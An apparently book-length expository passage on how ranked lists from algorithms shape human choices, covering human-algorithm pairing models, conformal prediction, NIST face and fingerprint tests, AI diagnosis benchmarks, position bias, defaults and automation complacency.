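The 90% in the example was an assumption. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) presents a model that produces this number. An algorithm and a person each rank the same *n* items, and both make mistakes. The algorithm passes its top *k* items to the person, who must choose from them and picks the one they ranked highest. The algorithm decides alone when *k* = 1, and the person does when *k* = *n*.

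Donahue and colleagues mainly use the Mallows model, a standard one in research on rankings, to set how likely each ranking is. A ranking that puts *d* pairs of items in the wrong order gets the weight e^(−φ*d*), where φ is an accuracy parameter above zero. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the probabilities. A higher φ makes mistakes rarer. The table shows the probabilities for three items, numbered from best to worst, with φ = 1.

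| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Weight | Probability | List of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1.000 | 48.6% | 1, 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 0.368 | 17.9% | 1, 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0.368 | 17.9% | 2, 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 0.135 | 6.6% | 2, 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 0.135 | 6.6% | 3, 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 0.050 | 2.4% | 3, 2 |

Item 1 comes first in the top two rows, so the algorithm alone is right 66.5% of the time. In this case, the person alone is equally accurate. The algorithm's list of two contains item 1 in 91.0% of cases.

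The person now chooses from that list. In 66.5% of cases, the list contains items 1 and 2, and the person ranks 1 above 2 with a probability of 73.1%. In 24.5%, it contains items 1 and 3, which are easier to tell apart, and the person ranks 1 above 3 with a probability of 84.4%. The joint success rate is 0.665 × 0.731 + 0.245 × 0.844, or 69.3%. In terms of the earlier formula, the list contains the best item 91.0% of the time, and the person then picks it 76.1% of the time.

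In 10,000 cases, the person picks the right item in 1,864 where the algorithm had put a wrong one first, and picks a wrong item in 1,587 where it had put the right one first. The net gain is 277 cases, or 2.8 points.

Donahue and colleagues prove that, under the Mallows model, a list of two always helps if the person and the algorithm are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. The proof matches every rescue with one spoiled case. In one rescue, for example, the algorithm ranks the items 3, 1, 2 and the person ranks them 1, 2, 3, so the list holds 3 and 1 and the person picks 1. Swapping items 1 and 3 in both rankings gives the algorithm 1, 3, 2 and the person 3, 2, 1. The person now picks 3, which makes this a spoiled case. In any rescue on a list of two, the algorithm ranked the best item second, so the swap removes exactly one wrong pair from the algorithm's ranking. It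 adds at least one to the person's ranking. The spoiled case therefore has at least as many wrong pairs in total as the rescue, so it is never more likely. In this example, the spoiled case has four wrong pairs and the rescue has two, which makes the rescue about seven times as likely.

This result requires the person's ranking to be independent of the algorithm's. The model represents anchoring with a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly the algorithm's ranking influences the person's. At a weight of 1, the person treats the algorithm's ranking as the truth and adds mistakes to it. Donahue and colleagues prove that the pair then always does worse than the algorithm alone, however accurate each is, if the list contains more than one item but not all of them. In the three-item example, the success rate drops to 55.2%. In every 10,000 cases, the person now corrects a wrong top choice by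 the algorithm only 658 times and replaces a right one with a wrong one 1,789 times.

A fully anchored person in this model departs from the algorithm's order for reasons unrelated to which item is best. Always taking the first option would instead give 66.5%. Real people presumably keep some independent judgment, so partial anchoring matters more. For the three-item example, the model's formula gives 66.1% at an anchoring weight of 0.25 and 62.4% at 0.5. The pair loses its advantage over the algorithm at about 0.22, so even fairly mild anchoring cancels the benefit. In simulations with five items, Donahue and colleagues found that the pair kept an advantage only when anchoring was weak or the list was short, and that with enough anchoring the best list had one item.

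The person's accuracy also matters more than the algorithm's. Suppose the person has φ = 1.3, and so is right 74.2% of the time alone, while the algorithm has φ = 1. Together they do about a tenth of a percentage point better than the person alone. If the two values are swapped, the pair is right only 71.4% of the time, almost three points below the algorithm alone. A good algorithm nearly always puts the best item on the list, so improving it further adds little, whereas the person's accuracy affects every final choice. With three items and a list of two, the pair does better than a more accurate algorithm alone only if the algorithm is barely more accurate than the person.

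That is discouraging for any field in which the software already outperforms the people using it, but the model is pessimistic in assuming that a person is equally accurate in every case. A doctor with information unavailable to the software, such as what the patient touched yesterday, may be much more accurate than the software in a few cases and leave its ranking unchanged in the rest. Donahue and colleagues also simulated a second model, in which the person and the algorithm each receive the items' true values with random noise added. It showed the same broad pattern, including the harm from anchoring.

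### Long lists and rare species

When lists are long, the number of options can strongly affect the chance that the person picks correctly. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) studied this in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, using photographs from Pl@ntNet, an app that suggests species for a user's picture of a plant. Their main Pl@ntNet dataset covers 1,081 species, a few very common and most rare. They compared several ways of building lists with 90% coverage.

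| Method | Average list length | Species with coverage of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all species | 1.57 | 421 |
| Probabilities divided by how common each species is | 2.57 | 180 |
| Separate threshold for each species | 780 | 0 |

The single threshold has excellent overall coverage and average list length, but for more than a third of the species, its lists usually omit the right answer. Ding and colleagues therefore also measured macro-coverage, the average of the coverage for each species, which counts rare species as much as common ones. Dividing by how common each species is adds one option to the average list and more than halves the number of badly covered species.

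Ding and colleagues simulated two kinds of user to see how the lists would affect users' success. The expert verifier recognises the right species whenever the list contains it, so its success rate equals the coverage. The random guesser picks any species on the list with equal probability, so its chance of being right is 50% with a list of two that contains the answer and almost zero with a list of 780. They also simulated a user who acts as an expert half the time and guesses the rest. This user is right 75% of the time with a list of two that contains the answer, and 50.1% of the time with a list of 780.

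The separate thresholds worked well only when most users were experts. The two methods with short lists worked well for every mix of users, and the adjusted one was more even across species. Designers can therefore aim for coverage if they know that the users are experts, but should otherwise keep the lists short.

Ding and colleagues also tried giving extra weight to 33 at-risk species. This brings the measure closer to the harm caused by errors, since missing an endangered plant matters more than missing a common one. Coverage of those species improved and the lists grew slightly, with no visible harm to results for the other species. They acknowledge that their simulation omits effort, even though a perfect expert would still have to search through 780 species to find the right one.

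### Face searches with and without a reviewer

In face recognition, testers use separate measures for software whose results a person will check and software that works alone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests programs that compare one face with a database of millions. In its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) and a later edition (NIST, 2021), the rate of missed people depends on the number of people in the database (N), the number of candidates examined (R) and a threshold for the similarity score (T).

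In investigation mode the threshold is zero. The program returns the R most similar faces, however weak the resemblance, and an examiner looks through them. A miss means the right face is not among them, so the miss rate is 100% minus the top-R accuracy.

In identification mode the threshold is above zero, and the program returns only faces that score at or above it. Raising the threshold produces more misses but fewer false alarms, so testers need a second measure, the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return somebody. The rate is useless in investigation mode, where every search returns candidates. Neurotechnology, which sells biometric software, describes the miss rate at a fixed false positive rate as the measure for fully automated operation.

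A longer candidate list lowers the miss rate, but the miss rate doesn't measure the extra work for the examiner. In one NIST fingerprint test, a program missed the right print in 7.8% of searches when only the first candidate counted, 5.8% with the top ten and 4.6% with the top hundred. Going from ten candidates to a hundred finds about 12 more people in 1,000 searches. An examiner who looks at every candidate would make 90,000 extra comparisons in those searches, or nearly 7,800 for each additional person found.

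With clean prints, the choice of measure hardly matters. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale* reports that one company's program, tested on index fingers, missed 2 people in 10,000 when the first candidate counted regardless of score, and 3 in 10,000 when the program also had to keep false positives to at most one search in 1,000.

NIST's August 2025 report on face recognition still included an investigation mode, according to Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm’s consistent performance in NIST tests*. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its program had come first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including one against 12 million people, and had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% in a year. The company gave no error rates and didn't specify whether the 40% applies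 to searches with or without a threshold. A police force whose examiners review lists would need to know this. It would also need to know how often they pick the wrong face from a good list, which neither mode measures.

### Top-10 scores for AI diagnosis

Researchers who test AI on difficult diagnoses commonly report how often the correct diagnosis appears in a list of ten. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from case conferences in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which an expert reasons aloud about a real patient. For 377 of these cases, the system being tested must give ten ranked diagnoses. Another language model then checks whether the correct diagnosis is on the list and where. Its judgments matched those of physicians on 86% of lists, so a difference of a few points between two systems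 may not mean much.

The score also depends on how early in the case the system makes its list. Given only the first event in a patient's history, OpenAI's o3 model listed the true diagnosis in 27% of cases. By the fifth event, that figure had risen by 28 percentage points. Over the whole history, the average rank of the true diagnosis improved by only 0.30 places. More information mainly helped the model include the true diagnosis on its list. Many of the diagnoses added later were probably for hard cases and entered at low ranks, which limited the improvement in the average.

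Buckley and colleagues also gave referral letters for 72 patients to their own system, CaBot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Earlier doctors had been unable to diagnose these patients, but the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme, had later found or suggested a diagnosis for each.

| Patients | Diagnosis named anywhere | Diagnosis named as top pick |
|---|---|---|
| All 72 | 63.9% | 48.6% |
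| 26 whom the network evaluated and diagnosed | 50.0% | 46.2% |
| 46 with a diagnosis suggested from records alone | 71.7% | 45.7% |
| 26 whose letters did not mention the diagnosis | 30.8% | 23.1% |

Over all 72 patients, a doctor who considers every diagnosis CaBot lists would have to recognise the true one more than 76% of the time to do better than CaBot's top pick. For the 26 patients whom the network evaluated, the diagnoses below the top pick added one correct answer. They added 12 for the other 46 patients, but "correct" there means only that a diagnosis matched the network's leading hypothesis. The last row is the most sobering, because some of the letters contained the answer.

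In 143 of the journal's cases, an older OpenAI model, o1, listed the true diagnosis 78.3% of the time and ranked it first 52% of the time, according to epocrates, a medical reference service reporting on a study in *Science*. CaBot was tested on different patients, so these results do not show that o1 is better.

A list of diagnoses can also be poor even if it includes the right disease, because a doctor uses the list to decide what to test for next. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reports a study in which 21 language models worked through 29 published cases, receiving the information step by step. The models were good at naming the final diagnosis, but each failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate list of possibilities.

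The *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, run by the company Cortico Health, scores models by loss instead. A model loses 7 points for completely missing a serious illness and 1 point for raising the alarm over a harmless one. Among models current in autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, but its score is not statistically distinguishable from those of four others, including GPT-6 Astra. Cortico Health chose the 7-to-1 ratio by its own judgement, and a different ratio could change the order.

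### What to measure in the people who choose

None of these scores involves a real person, though some use simulated people. To find out how a list affects people's choices, testers need to sort their cases into three groups: cases where the first option is right, where the right option is lower on the list, and where it is missing. Overall accuracy can hide large differences between these groups.

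Suppose two teams of doctors use system B, which has 70, 25 and 5 such cases in every 100, as an advisory list.

| Team | First option right | Right option lower down | Right option missing | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 70 of 70 | 8 of 25 | 2 of 5 | 80 |
| Blue | 60 of 70 | 17 of 25 | 3 of 5 | 80 |

Both teams score 80%, but Red mostly accepts the first option, while Blue mostly decides for itself. Suppose the clinic buys a new camera, and the first option is now right in only 50 cases, with the right one lower down in 45. If the doctors behave as before, Red's total falls to about 66 and Blue's to about 76. The clinic could have predicted this from each team's accuracy when the first option is wrong, but not from the overall score.

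Those cases are rare when the system is good. System A ranks the right option second or third in only four of every 100 cases, so collecting 50 would take about 1,250 ordinary cases. Testers can add extra cases of this kind and adjust the totals afterwards, but doctors who keep seeing wrong first options may start to check more than they would at work.

When the list omits the right option, testers should count how often people still find it and compare that with how often people find it without a list. On some of the blurred and frosted photographs, people who saw no list did better than people with ten suggestions. Testers should also count how often people abandon a list that contains the answer.

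Time should also be reported separately for cases where the first option is right and cases where it is wrong. A doctor who takes four seconds in both cases is probably not checking, whatever the accuracy. The time available also limits which measure is realistic. System B's figure of 85.5% applies only if the doctor weighs three diagnoses for every patient. If that takes two minutes and the clinic allows thirty seconds, many patients will get the first option unchecked, and the clinic might be better off with System A.

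## How the order and length of a list affect the choice

People are more likely to look at the option at the top of a list, they tend to trust it more because it comes first, and it is often the best one, since the system ranked it highest. If doctors choose a program's first diagnosis in 70% of cases, that figure alone can't show whether they judged the diagnoses well, deferred to the ranking, or read no further than the first one.

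### Seen more, trusted more, or better

Researchers who study web search use the position-based model to separate these advantages. In its simplest form, it multiplies two chances:

chance of choice = chance that the person examines the option × chance that the person accepts it after examining it

The chance that a person examines an option depends only on its position, and the chance that they accept it after examining it depends only on the option itself. This version leaves out trust, but a researcher can add it by letting the chance of acceptance vary with position too.

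Suppose recruiting software shows applicants P and Q, one above the other, and recruiters can invite either, both or neither. Half of the recruiters see P on top, and the other half see Q on top. The table gives invented results.

| Applicant | Opened when first | Invited when first | Opened when second | Invited when second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 54% | 60% | 27% |
| Q | 90% | 36% | 60% | 18% |

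Moving down one place halves the invitations for both applicants, partly because recruiters open the lower file two thirds as often (60% against 90%). The rest of the drop comes from trust, since recruiters who open P's file invite P 60% of the time when P is listed first (54/90) but 45% of the time when P is second (27/60). That is three quarters as often for the same file, and 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2.

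When the applicants hold the same position in the list, P gets 1.5 times as many invitations as Q, which reflects their difference in quality. A company that always listed P first would have seen invitation rates of 54% for P and 18% for Q, and might have concluded that P was three times as good.

Swapping two options measures only the total effect of position. To separate the effects of attention and trust, researchers also need a record of what people looked at, such as which files they opened. With longer lists, researchers can shuffle all the options, but this gives some users a poor list. Swapping neighbouring options does less harm. The model also fails for people who stop at the first good option, because whether they look at Q then depends on how good P is.

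In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues recorded the eye movements of students using Google. The students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first one far more. They still favoured whichever result came first when the researchers secretly swapped the two. In a related experiment, *In Google We Trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007), students kept choosing high positions even when the researchers put less relevant results there. Quality still affected their choices, but less than it should have. Both studies tested students looking up facts with little at stake, so the results may not apply to experts.

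### Moving the true match in fingerprint lists

Police software compares a fingerprint from a crime scene with a database of known prints and returns a ranked list of candidates. An examiner then decides whether any of them matches. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether the order of the list affects that decision. The journal version is *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012).

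The 23 examiners in the first experiment did the comparisons as part of their normal work, without knowing they were in a study. Each received 160 crime-scene prints of medium or low quality, half with a list of 10 candidates and half with a list of 20. About half the lists contained the true match, which the researchers had put at the top, near the top, near the bottom or last. Examiners had to compare every candidate with the print and record an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result.

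A miss here means that the examiner excluded the true match or called it inconclusive. A false match means identifying the wrong person's print.

| Position of the true match | Missed |
|---|---|
| First | 26.2% |
| Second or third | 28.3% |
| Near the bottom | 31.3% |
| Last | 26.3% |

These differences were not statistically significant, possibly because examiners had to compare all the candidates even after finding a match. Some jurisdictions let examiners stop at the first identification, so an examiner there who accepts a false match near the top might never examine the true one.

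Examiners spent less time on the lower positions. They spent longest on the true match when it came first, and they missed fewer matches when they took longer. In quick comparisons, they were more likely to miss a match below first place than one at the top, but this gap shrank as they took more time. The researchers didn't control the time, so hurrying may have caused the misses, or examiners may have moved on quickly from prints that looked unpromising.

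False matches were much rarer than misses, with 49 in 3,680 lists. In 37 of the 49, the examiner had identified more than one print in the same list, which suggests they pressed the wrong button. With or without those 37, the false matches clustered in the first two positions. The database held only about 3,000 people's prints, so a search of millions would probably return more lookalikes and might produce more errors.

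The software ranks similar prints higher, so false matches could have clustered near the top because of similarity instead of position. Dror and Wertheim reject this explanation because false matches also occurred near the top of lists that contained the true match lower down. Their argument isn't conclusive, because examiners missed more than a quarter of the true matches, and an examiner who has dismissed the true match might well choose the next most similar print, which the software has placed near the top.

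A second experiment tested the effect of position more directly by shuffling some of the lists so that their rank no longer reflected similarity. False matches still clustered at the top, but there were only 31 across all the lists, and the analysis combined shuffled and unshuffled lists. Examiners also missed more true matches in the shuffled lists, though this may be partly because those matches had lower displayed scores on average. In a third experiment, neither shuffling nor the position of the true match had an overall effect on misses. The evidence that position causes false matches is therefore suggestive but based on few errors, and the evidence that it causes misses is weaker.

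### Faces that nearly match

Passport offices use similar lists to catch people applying under a false name. Software compares the applicant's photograph with existing passport photographs, and a member of staff checks the most similar faces. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested how well people do this check, using lists of eight faces from a database of more than a million. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the applicant. The researchers shuffled every list, so rank can't explain the errors people made.

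Participants had 18 seconds to pick the matching face or say that it was absent.

| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist face examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport staff had served for eight years on average and checked about 60 lists a day, but they did no better than untrained people. Within each group of staff, accuracy was unrelated to length of service. The specialists did much better, but there were only seven of them. The study also can't show whether training or natural ability made the difference.

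The specialists' advantage came entirely from making fewer false matches. When the right face was on the list, they picked a wrong one about 20 percentage points less often than the other groups. When it was absent, their error rate was about 25 points lower. But they were just as likely as everyone else to say the right face was absent when it was there. In a passport office, a missed match lets a fraudulent application through, while in a police search, a false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. One of the researchers wrote in Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) that the average person chooses the wrong face 40% of the time.

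At work, the passport staff rarely see a true match. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, so someone checking 60 lists a day would see a fraudulent application about once every seven working days. Laboratory studies suggest that people are worse at detecting things they seldom see, so the staff may miss a larger share of matches at work than they did in the test.

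White and colleagues suggest halving the published accuracy of face software to estimate how accurate the software and a reviewer would be together. This is only a rough guide, because their 48% includes lists without the right face, whereas the published figures cover only searches for people in the database. They also point out that the software finds more strangers who closely resemble the applicant when it searches a larger database, which makes the reviewer's task harder.

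Longer lists make the choice harder. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, found that both novices and experienced reviewers made more false matches and fewer correct ones with lists of 100 faces than with shorter lists. They were also slower and less confident. Those who found the right face usually did so quickly, while those who failed to find it tended to guess.

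Even a small loss of accuracy can cancel the benefit of a longer list. In the NIST fingerprint test described earlier, going from ten candidates to a hundred raised the share of lists that contained the right print from 94.2% to 95.4%. Suppose a reviewer picks the right print 70% of the time when a list of ten contains it. If that rate falls below 69.1% with the longer list, the reviewer will make fewer correct picks overall.

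### Marked applicants in no particular order

Software can also influence a choice without ranking the options. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to choose three of five job applicants for interview. Two applicants were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and these four had résumés that suited the job about equally well. The fifth was clearly unqualified and served as an attention check. Participants first chose without help. In three later rounds, the screen marked some applicants as recommended by an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the recommendations themselves.

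The analysis covers 528 participants and 1,526 rounds. It excludes rounds in which someone chose the unqualified applicant or an error affected the recommendations. In each remaining round, the participant chose three of the four qualified applicants, and so included either both White applicants or both of the other qualified applicants. The table shows the estimated chance that participants included both White applicants.

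| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One White applicant and one other | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly White applicants | 75% | 70% |
| Mostly the others | 25% | 23% |
| Both White applicants only | 90% | 85% |
| Both of the others only | 9% | 14% |

The "mostly White" recommendations imitated the bias that Wilson and colleagues had measured in real language models, and the "mostly the others" recommendations reversed it. In these moderate conditions, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the recommendations. When the software consistently favoured one group, participants followed it in about 85% to 91% of rounds.

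Because the qualified applicants were about equally good, following a recommendation had no obvious downside. The experiment shows that marking an applicant as recommended can decide a near-tie, and that many such small decisions can add up to severe discrimination. It can't show how often people would choose a weak applicant over a strong one because the weak one was recommended.

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, tested a less evenly matched choice. They asked 694 people who screened job applicants professionally to evaluate one suitable and one unsuitable résumé. Some participants also received a recommendation, from an algorithm or a human expert, that could favour either résumé. Participants trusted the human expert more than the algorithm, but when the algorithm recommended the unsuitable applicant, they favoured that applicant.

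People's opinion of a recommendation is a poor guide to whether it affects them. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to include both White applicants for a high-status job when the software recommended only the other applicants. Some participants first took a test of unconscious racial associations. This appeared to shift choices by about 13% towards applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

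### Whether more options lead to better judgment

Designers often show several options, hoping people will compare them. In Zhang and colleagues' image-labelling experiment, showing ten suggestions worked on hard, unfamiliar images when the list usually included the right label, but people did better with a single suggestion when the list usually omitted it.

A weak option can distort the choice even if nobody picks it. In the attraction effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the others makes people more likely to choose the better of the two. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova, 2024) describes the effect as robust in several kinds of decision, including hiring by human recruiters.

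The diversion software could produce this effect by accident. Suppose there is another airport, E, just beyond A, with ratings of 0.88 for closeness, 0.36 for runway margin and 0.58 for weather. E is slightly worse than A in every respect, but still scores 0.66 and takes third place from C. The captain now sees A, B and E, and no longer sees C, which was a real alternative. E is no reason to prefer A to B, but it makes A look better, because A beats E on every rating, while B is farther away than E and has worse weather. Similar options tend to get similar scores, so ranked lists can easily contain near-copies.

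A long list may also make people put off choosing or feel less satisfied with their choice, an effect psychologists call choice overload. *When Choice Is Demotivating* (Iyengar and Lepper, 2000) reports the best-known experiment, in which shoppers saw a display of either 6 or 24 jams. Later, 30% of those who stopped at the small display bought a jam, compared with 3% of those who stopped at the large one.

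Later studies often failed to find choice overload. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 50 experiments in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* and found an average effect of almost zero, with large differences between experiments. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *Choice Overload*, argued that this average hides the conditions under which overload occurs. In their analysis, adding options was more likely to cause overload when the options were hard to compare, the task was difficult or people were unsure what they wanted.

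The two analyses are compatible, because an effect that appears only under some conditions can average out to zero. A captain comparing airports at night seems to meet at least two of Chernev and colleagues' conditions. But most of this research measures whether people buy something or feel satisfied, and a captain must choose an airport. The experiments with faces and images are better evidence about decision aids because they measure whether people choose correctly.

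### Scores, colours and preselected options

Many systems display a score beside each option. Unlike the order alone, scores can show how close the options are, but they are easy to misread. For example, a face-matching score of 98 out of 100 does not mean a 98% chance that two photographs show the same person, and a search of a million faces might return several strangers with that score.

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested the effect of such scores on 149 people with no special training. Participants compared a suspect's photograph with three faces supposedly found by software, with scores of 98, 90 and 84. None of the faces was the suspect's, and the researchers had assigned the scores at random.

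| Displayed score | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of those who picked a face |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

Participants rated the faces with higher scores as more similar to the suspect, but were no more likely to pick them. The face with a score of 98 always came first and the face with 84 always came last, so position alone might explain the ratings. About three quarters of participants picked one of the three innocent people, which is a more serious problem than a small shift in ratings.

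The same participants also compared another suspect with three faces shown with short biographies instead of scores. Of those who picked a face, 51% chose the man with previous convictions for similar crimes, although the researchers had assigned the biographies at random. Background information may sway people more than a score does, but the suspect and candidates were Black in this task and White in the other, so the results are not directly comparable.

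Dror and Wertheim also tested whether score gaps affected fingerprint examiners by spreading the displayed scores further apart in some lists. The wider gaps had no overall effect on misses. But in their third experiment, examiners spent longer on prints with higher scores, so the scores may still have influenced how carefully they looked.

How a screen displays scores can make the gaps between them look larger or smaller. If the captain's screen used bars starting at zero, A's bar would be only 8% longer than C's. If the bars started at 0.60, A's would be more than twice as long. Colours can also exaggerate a small gap. If scores of at least 0.65 are green and lower ones amber, then A and B are green and C is amber, even though C is only 0.03 behind B. The captain might reasonably take amber as a warning about C, although it only means that C scored below a cutoff an engineer chose.

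Hiding the scores and shuffling the list would remove these influences. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) reports that one fingerprint service was considering this but needed more research first. But the order is often useful. System A from the earlier example put the right option first in 80 of the 84 cases where the list contained it. A doctor who couldn't see the order would lack that information and might well make more mistakes.

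Preselecting the first option affects the choice more directly, because the person can choose it without examining it. Suppose a doctor checks a program's first diagnosis in 60% of cases and accepts it in half of those. If the doctor never selects a diagnosis without checking it, the doctor chooses the first one in 30% of cases. If the program preselects it and the doctor presses "confirm" in the 40% of cases where the doctor doesn't check, the doctor chooses it in 70% of cases, although the doctor's judgment of it hasn't changed.

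Preselection also affects people who do think about the choice. In *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies, mostly on topics like consumer choices and organ donation. They found that people chose an option considerably more often when it was the default, although the effect varied widely. The effect was stronger when people took the default as a recommendation, which a doctor has good reason to do when diagnostic software has already ticked a box.

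## Why people accept wrong recommendations: attention, workload and time

A doctor who confirms a preselected diagnosis without reading it may never have consciously decided to trust the software. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) attributes most overreliance to attention. People learn from experience that an aid is usually right, and they gradually shift their attention to other things.

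### How a good record reduces checking

Suppose a doctor starts using the rash program and at first compares every diagnosis it suggests with the patient's history. If the program is right for 98 patients in 100, there is a 67% chance that the doctor's first 20 checks find nothing wrong (0.98²⁰ = 0.67). Those checks take time and change nothing, so the doctor begins to skip some. Because the program is nearly always right, skipping checks rarely causes harm, and this encourages the doctor to skip more. Noticing a failure encourages the doctor to check more, but a doctor who checks less also notices fewer failures.

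People are more likely to accept a wrong recommendation when other tasks compete for the attention they need to check it. A doctor may skip a check to answer a ringing phone, because someone will soon complain about an unanswered call but usually not about a skipped check. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that people monitor automation poorly mainly when they have several things to do at once.

A doctor can also open the patient's file and look straight at a line that contradicts the program without taking it in. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. It is hard for an observer to detect because the doctor appears to have checked the file.

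Parasuraman and Manzey report that both experts and beginners rely too much on automation, and that practice and instructions don't prevent it. This fits their explanation, since experts have had more time to learn that an aid is reliable. Experts may still make fewer errors than beginners.

Checking less is sometimes reasonable. If a doctor takes 20 seconds to check each recommendation and the program is wrong once in 50 cases, the doctor spends about 17 minutes checking for every error found. That is a good use of time if the error could be a missed cancer, but perhaps not if it would only mean the wrong moisturiser. Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued in *Attention and Complacency* that researchers should call people complacent only if they check less than an ideal operator would.

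### One wrong diagnosis after eighteen right ones

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, worked out which instrument readings a person needed to confirm each diagnosis, then recorded which of those readings people opened.

The 56 participants, all engineering students, supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, they had to identify its cause, order a repair and keep the air safe in the meantime. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

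One group worked without an aid. The other three had aids that gave the same diagnoses but differed in what they did after that. The researchers warned these three groups that the aid was imperfect and told them to check each diagnosis. The aids gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one.

| Aid | Participants who got the last fault wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 |
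| Diagnosis and a list of actions | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis, list of actions and automatic repair after confirmation | 5 of 14 |

The differences between the three aids were not statistically significant, though groups of 14 are too small to rule out a substantial difference. Overall, 18 of the 42 people with an aid made the commission error.

Only seven of those 18 had skipped a necessary reading, while the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. People who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, presumably because the readings didn't fit the diagnosis. Those who missed it spent their usual time on each reading.

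In a second experiment, 88 students used the most automated aid. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before giving a wrong one at the end.

| Experience before the final wrong diagnosis | Followed it after 5 correct diagnoses | Followed it after 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
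| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

An early failure by the aid reduced the errors from nine in 44 to two in 44. It also lowered people's trust in the aid, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They continued to check more thoroughly even after their trust recovered. Among people who worked through the longer session, those who had seen the aid fail opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those who had not.

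But errors did not increase after a longer run of correct diagnoses, even though the idea of gradually declining attention suggests they would. In the first experiment, too, participants gradually stopped opening readings that were only useful but still opened nearly all the necessary ones. Both experiments lasted hours, while a doctor may use the same program for years, so the decline may take longer to appear.

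The researchers stopped the second simulation as soon as each person had responded to the final diagnosis, and asked them what they had seen. Of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not checked all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly, and three of these said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

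Manzey and colleagues interpret the four cases as looking without seeing. Another possible explanation is faulty memory. The wrong diagnosis implied a normal nitrogen flow, so the three may have filled a gap in their memory with what they expected. Either way, the reading did not affect their decision. Only four of the 77 people who caught the error had similar trouble recalling what they had checked.

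### What more automation saves and costs

While the most automated aid in the first experiment was working correctly, its users identified faults in 20.9 seconds on average, compared with more than 28 seconds for the other two aided groups, although all three groups received the same diagnosis. Its users also reported the largest drop in workload.

Users of this aid saved some of that time by checking less. To confirm the most complex faults, people had to adjust the system and watch what happened, and these users skipped that step more often. When the researchers took the aids away, these users were slightly worse than at the start at keeping the oxygen level safe. Users of the other aids, who had been doing that work by hand, had improved.

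Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) found this trade-off more widely in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and, less consistently, workload fell. But people understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. These problems were most likely to appear when a system went from analysing information to selecting an action, as a ranked list of airports does and a map with fuel predictions does not.

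Suppose a more automated version of the rash program saves 30 seconds per patient, but doctors miss 60% of its errors instead of 40%. If the program is wrong for one patient in 100, then over 1,000 patients it saves more than eight hours, and doctors miss two more wrong diagnoses. A clinic manager would see the saved time every day but might never find out about the two extra errors.

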